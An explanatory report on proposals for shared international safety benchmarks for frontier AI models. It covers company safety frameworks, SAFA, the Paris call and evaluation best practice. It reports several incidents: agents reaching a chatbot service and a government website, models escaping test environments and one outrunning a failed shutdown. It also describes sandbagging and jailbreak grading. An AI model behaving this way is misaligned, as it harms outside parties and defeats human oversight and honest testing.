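# Shared International Safety Benchmarks for Frontier AI Models: Transparency Reports, Red-Teaming, Robustness Metrics and Explainability Evaluations

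## What a safety benchmark for a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safety benchmark for frontier models is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. Testers run it on many models to find out how much harm each could help cause, or how well its protections work. Governments, standards bodies and model developers have proposed that everyone run some of the same tests and report the results in the same form. For now, developers do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes, and each follows its own rules.

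### Evaluation, benchmark and standard

An evaluation is any planned test of a model with a stated purpose, tasks and scoring. It becomes a benchmark when testers run it on many models with the same items and scoring rule. A standard is an agreed written procedure or requirement. It may require testers to use a certain benchmark, but models are not scored on the standard itself.

Car safety testing illustrates the difference between an evaluation, a benchmark, a standard and a result quite well. An engineer who puts a dummy in one car, crashes the car into a wall and reads the sensors in the dummy's chest has carried out an evaluation. A laboratory that puts the same type of dummy in every new car, uses the same barrier and speed, and converts the sensor readings into points by one rule is running a benchmark. The standard is the protocol, the document in which the testing bodies agreed which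 dummy to use, how to seat it, how fast the car should travel and how points become stars. The star rating in the brochure is the published result, and a buyer can use it to compare two cars only because both were tested under the same protocol.

DualChem is a benchmark for AI models that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built with a US government centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit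 fell, but they did not find this pattern.

Scale also kept the questions private, because models "overfit" to tests that everyone has seen. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. DualChem's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure, depends on whether a score of 67% reflects the help a novice would really get. DualChem would become a standard only if testers agreed in writing to run it, or a similar test, in a specified way.

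### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, testers might give a model software with a flaw that only they know about and see whether the model produces a working attack.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections work. Here the testers would leave the public product's filters on, ask it for the attack, and keep rewording the request until they get it or give up.

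A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted. For example, testers might give the model an ordinary coding job, leave an unrelated server within reach, and record whether the model breaks into it. Such behavior also matters outside tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on TechCrunch, describes a security incident in which an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools) gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

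A high attack-writing score is bad news unless the safeguard score is also high, so a single "safety score" that averaged the two would mean very little. DualChem measures capability by accuracy and safeguards by the share of risky questions a model answers. Propensity can also distort a capability result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, lists "sandbagging" as an area of research. A model sandbags when it performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. OpenAI either adjusts the test until it draws out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, or assumes a cautious upper bound on that ability.

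Testers also have to say whether they tested a model or a system. The model is the trained network, stored as a large set of numbers called weights. The system is the model plus everything the developer puts around it, including instructions, tools, filters, account checks and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in a closed computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's protections. Alignment training changes the model, while the other three belong to the system.

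A model that readily writes attack code can be part of a product that almost never releases any, because filters block it. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without those filters and may be able to remove its trained refusals, which is why Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats protecting the weights as a separate task from protecting the product. A model with good tools may also manage attacks that it could not manage alone, and Google tries to test for this by adding the tools and computing power that later users are likely to add. Two accurate results for the same model may therefore differ because one test covered the model alone and the other included its filters or tools.

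### The four elements

A shared set of safety procedures could combine four elements.

A transparency report is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, as well as system cards with new models.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave in prohibited ways, for instance through misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of the red team's goals that a judge counts as achieved under a stated rule.

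A robustness metric measures how well a property of a system holds under specified changes or pressures. If a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests in plain English but only 70 of them in translation, the metric would record that drop.

An explainability evaluation tests whether an explanation of a model's output, such as the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, accurately describes what produced the output. A closely related property, monitorability, is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning text or other signals. OpenAI wants the first shared safety threshold to prioritise monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

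Red-teaming, robustness metrics and explainability evaluations produce measurements, which developers can publish in transparency reports. Even if developers all used the same report template, they could fill it with numbers from completely different tests.

### Why developers' results differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework. In it, the developer names the risks it tests for, the level of capability at which a risk becomes serious (the threshold), and what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. These frameworks are company policies, separate from the documents that address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's transparency act and the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic also covers legal requirements in other documents.

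The risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google track only partly overlap. Anthropic has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. Google groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, and also covers cyber attacks, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Of the three, only Google has a level for harmful manipulation, and it calls that level exploratory.

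Developers that test for the same risk often measure it against different baselines. For its High biological level, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. Google compares with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model would presumably look a little less alarming against Anthropic's baseline, since the models of 2023 already gave some help. The difference is plainer for automated AI research, where one of Anthropic's two tests is a doubling of the rate of AI progress and one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

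Companies also test at different times. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI measures its tracked risks for each release that its framework covers. Anthropic produces Risk Reports on a regular schedule, and adds further analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks.

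The current versions differ widely, for example on cyber capability. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

| Framework | Cyber level | What a model at this level can do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Apply strong security controls, add misuse safeguards before outside release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
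| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Critical | With tools and no human help, build zero-day exploits of all severities for many hardened critical systems, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Protect the weights, with a recommended security level, and review the remaining risk, with a safety case, before outside release |
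| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | No definition | No specific step |

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the threats behind its four thresholds and may also discuss cyber risk, but a cyber result alone does not cross any threshold in its policy. Google's review of misuse safeguards applies only to external release, while OpenAI's rules also apply to internal use at its High capability level and to development at its Critical level.

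These differences began to matter in practice on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that the model, Astra, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Given the same evidence, Google's testers would presumably report Cyber uplift level 1, the same label they would give a much weaker model that had only just reached that level. Anthropic would have no cyber label to apply. A reader could not tell from any of this whether Astra is a better hacker than a rival's model.

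The documents are also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version, and it may no longer describe everything OpenAI does.

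There is a decent argument for letting each developer choose its own evaluations. Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in advance in 2024 because, it said, fixed tests may miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe but doesn't specify how the developer should make it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. These are reasons not to fix one benchmark for years, but they seem much weaker as reasons against several developers running the same test at around the same time. Developers could do that without agreeing on thresholds, just as two countries can use the same crash test with different pass marks.

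The frameworks already rely on comparisons between companies. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Anthropic promises, in certain circumstances, to match or exceed its competitors' risk reduction, "as far as we can tell". Both companies have to make these judgements without common measurements.

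### What exists internationally

As of early December 2026, no international body or group of governments appears to have adopted a set of benchmarks that combines transparency reports, red-teaming, robustness metrics and explainability evaluations. Existing efforts are partial or still in draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first best-practice guidance in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, describes work on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and states that it does not seek to mandate requirements.

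The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale covers cyber attacks and scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: how much capability it adds, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

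OpenAI has suggested basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, and on other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

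## The proposals for shared standards and the arguments over them

Since late 2024, governments and companies have started or proposed at least seven schemes for shared testing or oversight of frontier models. None has yet produced a test that every major developer must run. The schemes differ mainly in who would write the tests and whether any government could act on the results.

### The Network and the UK's best-practice work

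The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is the oldest of the seven. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UK now coordinates their work. The members exchange knowledge and try to agree on how to measure advanced models. As a group, they have no evident power to make a developer hand over a model or publish a result.

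The UK also has its own programme, in which its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models, uses what it learns to develop best practices, standards and protocols, and tries to persuade developers and governments to accept them. AISI's work on best practice for frontier developers, which it described on 12 October 2026, is part of this programme.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned industry body

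On 14 July 2026 (the date given in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement in which a US-led body would test frontier models before release. He compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

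ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes how the body would work. It would first use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, so a university's small model would presumably be exempt. Developers would send their frontier models to the body 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test each model for security, biological and other threats, and to see how well its guardrails resist attempts to get round them. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Most of the money would probably come from industry, Hassabis wrote, because large-scale testing needs scarce technical talent and a lot of computing power.

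By September the idea had changed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

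The loss of government oversight matters because FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had wanted a federal role too. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. A longer Chinese summary of the same report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

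SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. The working group hasn't decided who could join SAFA, or whether it would run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

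SAFA is best treated as a plan, because the detailed reports all rely on unnamed people familiar with the discussions and there seems to have been no confirmed launch.

### OpenAI's call for common measurements

While working on SAFA, OpenAI also made a proposal for governments. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, asked the United States to lead work on international technical standards. It called for a way to fit national and international standards together, common measurements, and common rules for reporting incidents.

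The measurements would cover capabilities, risks and safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). They would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI worries that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*).

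NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* mentions common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents. Suppose an AI agent accidentally accesses an outside company's server for ten minutes and changes nothing. One developer might log this as a software bug, while another might report it to the government. With a shared scale, both would have to file it the same way, which would make incident counts easier to compare across companies.

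OpenAI wants the existing AI safety institutes to do the technical work and CAISI to coordinate them, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI stressed that they would not amount to licences or compulsory checks before release.

OpenAI has asked for firmer rules at home. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before it adjourns in December. The two positions are compatible, since countries can share a measuring method and pass different laws about the results. But the same score could then stop a release in one country and have no effect in another.

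OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this as a way for institutions in different countries to trust each other's assessments.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the heads of several leading AI companies were due at the White House the next day, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and is not legally enforceable.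 It does little to make safety results comparable across companies, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without running any test that a rival also runs.

The Paris call deals much more with shared testing. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026, and the Dutch government published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories see a role for the Network in making results easier to compare,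 but they don't name a body to run the framework.

The lists of signatories don't quite match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also lists four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The call stayed open to new endorsements, so the three extra states probably joined late, though this wouldn't explain why Sakana AI is missing. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also include verification among the areas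 that need immediate results, while the Canadian version does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

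| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it would make common | Who would run it | Does it bind? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Methods for measuring advanced models | Its members, with the UK coordinating | No | Running since November 2024, renamed December 2025 |
| Hassabis's body | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Tests before release | A US body with federal oversight | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment | Proposed 14 July 2026 |
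| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | An industry body without government oversight | Undecided | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI's international standards | OpenAI | Measurements of capability, risk and self-improvement, and incident reports | AI safety institutes, with the US leading | Only where a country writes them into law | Proposed 21 September 2026, no target date |
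| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls and outside auditing | Each company, with its auditor | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| UK best-practice work | AISI | Technical practice at frontier developers | AISI | No | Described 12 October 2026 |
| Paris call | Nine states on the Dutch list, with companies and civil society groups | Evaluation methods and the format of published findings | No body named | No | Signed 9 November 2026, no timetable |

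### China, the United Nations and the calendar to the end of 2027

China belongs to none of these seven schemes. It has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, rather than one led by the United States. The two countries deeply distrust each other. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that developers slow down, Chinese state media described this as a disguised attempt to contain China, according to Exame. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had nevertheless agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. They could in principle use it to discuss common tests.

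At a UN Security Council discussion of AI on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards. A day earlier, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI. Neither call appears to have set out a testing procedure.

The coming year has few firm dates. Congress is due to adjourn in December 2026, which is also the three companies' first target date for SAFA, with early 2027 as their fallback. The United Kingdom holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to give AI a prominent place and advance international standards. The G20 could be important for shared standards because both the United States and China belong to it.

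Australia may produce binding rules sooner than any international group. On 10 November its government announced plans for mandatory standards requiring frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce the standards with penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the models covered. A company could therefore sign several of these documents and still, by the end of 2027, have run none of the same tests as its rivals.

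### Whether anyone needs to compare the results

The case for shared standards depends on four claims: that developers' results cannot be compared today, that a common protocol would make them comparable, that people could agree on it and revise it fast enough, and that the developers who matter would use it.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is good evidence that results are hard to compare. OpenAI argues that the same problem is growing between countries as each adopts its own evaluations, reporting duties and definition of an incident.

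Opponents mostly dispute that this matters. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Meta would leave each company responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

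This argument has some merit. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without an international protocol, because the model failed the company's own tests. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. In one incident on 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. Incentives evidently weren't strong enough to prevent these failures.

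Better incentives towards customers would not solve the problem of harm to people who are not customers. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that reports health insurance statistics. The people who run the website had not bought the agent, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer supplier. A government that wants to protect them needs to know which models are most likely to do such things, so it has to compare results from companies that all say they are careful.

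### What a common protocol could fix

A common protocol removes differences that come from the testing. Suppose one developer gives its testers two days to make a model write a cyber attack, and another gives them two weeks. If the second model does worse on safety, nobody can tell whether it is more dangerous or was just tested for longer. If both teams had one week, the same tools and the same targets, most of that doubt would go away.

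The Paris signatories have promised to work on methods and a format for publishing results, and the methods matter far more. But a protocol can't determine how much risk is acceptable, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states may take different approaches to overseeing models.

A more serious objection is that early standards make weak methods hard to replace. Suppose a standards body picks 200 hacking tasks in 2026 and treats any model that solves more than half as dangerous. If every new model solves all 200 a year later, the test can no longer distinguish models that are moderately good at hacking from exceptional ones. But by then companies have built their procedures around it, and governments may have written it into law. Officials would also find it awkward to admit that the test they used for last year's approvals has become worthless.

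Hassabis would put the tests through a voluntary trial, update them regularly and make them compulsory only after they have been shown to work. This seems sensible, but the published accounts of his plan don't explain how anyone would decide when a test is good enough. If the companies that must pass the test also have a large say in that decision, they will have reasons to prefer an easy one. OpenAI's proposal instead limits the damage a weak test can do by keeping the technical standard separate from the legal consequences, but this also gives the test less influence on what companies do.

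### Speed, competition law and who writes the rules

The Network took about 20 months from its founding to finish its first best-practice guidance, in July 2026. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released one frontier model and cancelled an update to it. A committee working at the Network's pace cannot write a new test for each model when models arrive this quickly.

Hassabis's 30-day window also raises a capacity problem. If six developers each released four frontier models a year, the testing body would have 24 models to assess, or about two at a time. Each assessment would need specialists in biology, hacking and several other fields. Some people in the industry reportedly already doubt that CAISI has the expertise or funding for this, though some of them are planning a body that might take over part of its work.

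Standardising slow-changing things separately from fast-changing ones would partly solve this problem. A rule that testers must name the exact model version and the tools it could use can last for years. The list of hacking tasks may need replacing every few months, and a technical team could do that without reopening the whole agreement. Appia's plan for modular specifications would allow this division. It would also partly address Anthropic's complaint that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

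The fastest route would be for a few companies to agree among themselves, as they hope to do through SAFA, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce US competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies would be making it harder for others to enter their market.

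How worrying this is depends on what the companies agree to do. Two developers that run the same hacking test can still compete on price, quality and release dates. If they agree that neither will release a model above a certain score until both are ready, they have also agreed on when to sell their products. A waiver for common measurements would therefore be much easier to defend than one for a coordinated slowdown, and it would help if its supporters kept the two requests separate.

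Smaller companies have other reasons to worry. If a full assessment cost five million dollars, the expense would be trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions but could take up a large part of a start-up's yearly budget. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier to address this. But SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders would help decide which competitors have to pay.

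Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, according to 李. They might have to follow SAFA's standards later, once their models are capable enough. They could avoid the early costs, but their largest competitors could have written the standards by then.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris call, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that he objects less to common standards than to a small group of companies controlling them. A body that published its drafts, admitted smaller developers and answered to a public authority would address much of this objection, but it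 would probably take longer to reach agreement.

### Whether the developers who matter would take part

OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA and signed both the White House accord and the Paris call. Google is also planning SAFA and signed the accord, but did not sign the Paris call. Meta signed only the accord, which contains little that would make Meta's results comparable with other developers'. No Chinese developer is involved in any of the three.

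Even a willing developer may not submit every model for outside testing. Anthropic decided not to give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. Some weeks later, Anthropic signed the Paris call, in which developers agree to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could withhold another model and plausibly argue that it had complied with that wording.

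Critics therefore have little faith in voluntary promises. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the Paris text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit also questions how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China.

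Access to markets gives governments some leverage. A developer that wants Australian customers would have to accept Australia's planned rules, and Hassabis proposes eventually applying the same pressure through the much larger American market. This pressure would work best on companies that sell through their own websites, because a regulator can fine them or block the service. It would work much less well on a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights, because people in Australia or the United States could download them and there might be no local company to hold responsible.

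Shared tests could still be useful if only some developers cooperated. If three large companies ran the same test, buyers and governments could at least compare those three. Outside testers can also run a benchmark on any publicly available model, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions. They need the developer's consent to test a model that is unreleased or used only internally, and a developer with an alarming result has the most to lose by agreeing.

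## What a shared evaluation procedure would contain

Whoever runs a shared test, whether a government institute or a body such as SAFA, will need instructions detailed enough that two laboratories would get roughly the same result. The most detailed instructions that several governments have agreed on appear to be in *Best Practice*, a voluntary guide of about 20 pages that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and assumed that they would use existing benchmarks.

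### Objective and construct

Evaluators start by writing down why they are testing. Someone choosing a model for a customer service desk needs to know how it usually performs at normal settings. Someone assessing the risk of cyber attacks needs to know the most it could do for a skilled user. In a companion post summarised by the AI Security Institute, INESIA, the French national institute for evaluating AI, suggests that evaluators also work out who will use the result and which findings would change what that person does next. The evaluation probably isn't worth running if no score would change that decision.

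Evaluators then define the construct, the abstract property they want to measure. The definition should be precise enough to determine which tasks belong in the test, and should state what the test excludes. If the construct has several parts, the Network recommends measuring them separately. For example, a model that knows plenty of biology could fail a biology test built on 50-page articles because it handles long texts poorly.

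Personality tests for language models are a good example of poor construct validity. Researchers have given models psychological questionnaires designed for people, which ask respondents to agree or disagree with statements about themselves. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a study which found that 81–90% of the apparent personality of frontier models came from directional response bias, compared with 9–16% in humans. This bias is a tendency to lean towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. A model with this bias might agree both that it is talkative and that it is quiet, so whether it looked like an extravert or an introvert would depend on which kind of statement the questionnaire contained more of.

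Such a model could get the same score every time, so a repeatable result can still measure the wrong thing. In another study from the same digest, six frontier models had to divide a fixed number of points among 12 kinds of behaviour, so they could not give every flattering trait a high score. The profiles were stable and differed between models. This design is better, but someone would still have to check the profiles against what the models do in real conversations.

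Safety tests can fail in the same way. Suppose every statement in a questionnaire about whether models would accept being shut down were worded so that "agree" was the safe answer. A model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score.

### Choosing a benchmark

Once the construct is defined, evaluators survey the public benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves. They record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry test is only related to the risk that a novice will make a weapon. To connect test results to that risk, evaluators need specialists and a plausible account of how an attack would happen.

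A benchmark also needs to be suitably difficult. Evaluators should avoid saturated benchmarks, which the best models have nearly solved, but low scores can come from bad questions as well as hard ones. AI Evaluation Digest describes a study of OpenML-CC18, a standard collection of data sets for testing programs that sort data into categories. Only about a sixth of the collection was really difficult. On the data sets that seemed hardest, a program built to get every answer wrong ranked above one that got every answer right, because the difficulty came mostly from noise in the data.

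Duplicate questions are another common flaw. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contains about 740 exact or near copies, 212 of them exact, according to a Google DeepMind study in the same digest. Its sections on clinical knowledge and college medicine share 78 questions, so a model that knows those answers gets credit for them twice. The researchers gave less weight to questions with similar meanings, as measured by software. But one pair they found differs only in that one question has "price ceiling" where the other has "price floor". These questions presumably have different correct answers, so the method may discount a good question.

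Contamination, the leak of test material into training data, is harder to detect from the questions alone. Even training on many questions in the same format may raise a model's score. The Network suggests keeping the questions or answers private, as Scale AI did with DualChem, but outsiders then can't look for the kinds of errors that researchers found in MMLU.

### Writing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of test procedures, including which questions to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. The Network adopts three principles for writing it from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: comparability, external validity (testing under conditions close to real use) and cost control. These principles often conflict. For example, realistic conversations are expensive to run and hard to repeat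 exactly.

To make results comparable, the Network advises evaluators to always score every model the same way. It allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. If the aim is to find out how models respond to one particular prompt, all evaluators have to use that prompt.

Evaluators also have to decide whether software should do the grading at all. Because automatic grading is easy, they may test what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. If they use a language model as the judge, they should compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. This comparison would matter for EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots act like clingy partners. According to AI Evaluation Digest, a Claude model judged all 22 models tested, and Claude models came top in four of the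 nine categories. Those models may have given the best answers, or the judge may have preferred answers that resembled its own. Human verdicts on a few hundred answers would help show which explanation is right.

### Elicitation and data splits

Elicitation can fail because of something as small as a vague prompt. If a model scores 40% with one and 60% once the instruction explains how to lay out the answer, the lower score understated its ability. The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments and advises evaluators to divide the questions into three sets with no overlap:

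- The exploratory set has perhaps two to five questions. Evaluators try things out on it by hand and read the answers closely.
- The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the questions. Evaluators use it to compare prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set has the other 20–30%. Evaluators don't look at it while tuning, and the reported score comes from this set alone.

The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It inflates scores even when everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions, or about 4.9 percentage points here. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would on average be about nine points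 too high. The evaluator would report about 69% for a prompt that would probably get about 60% on new questions.

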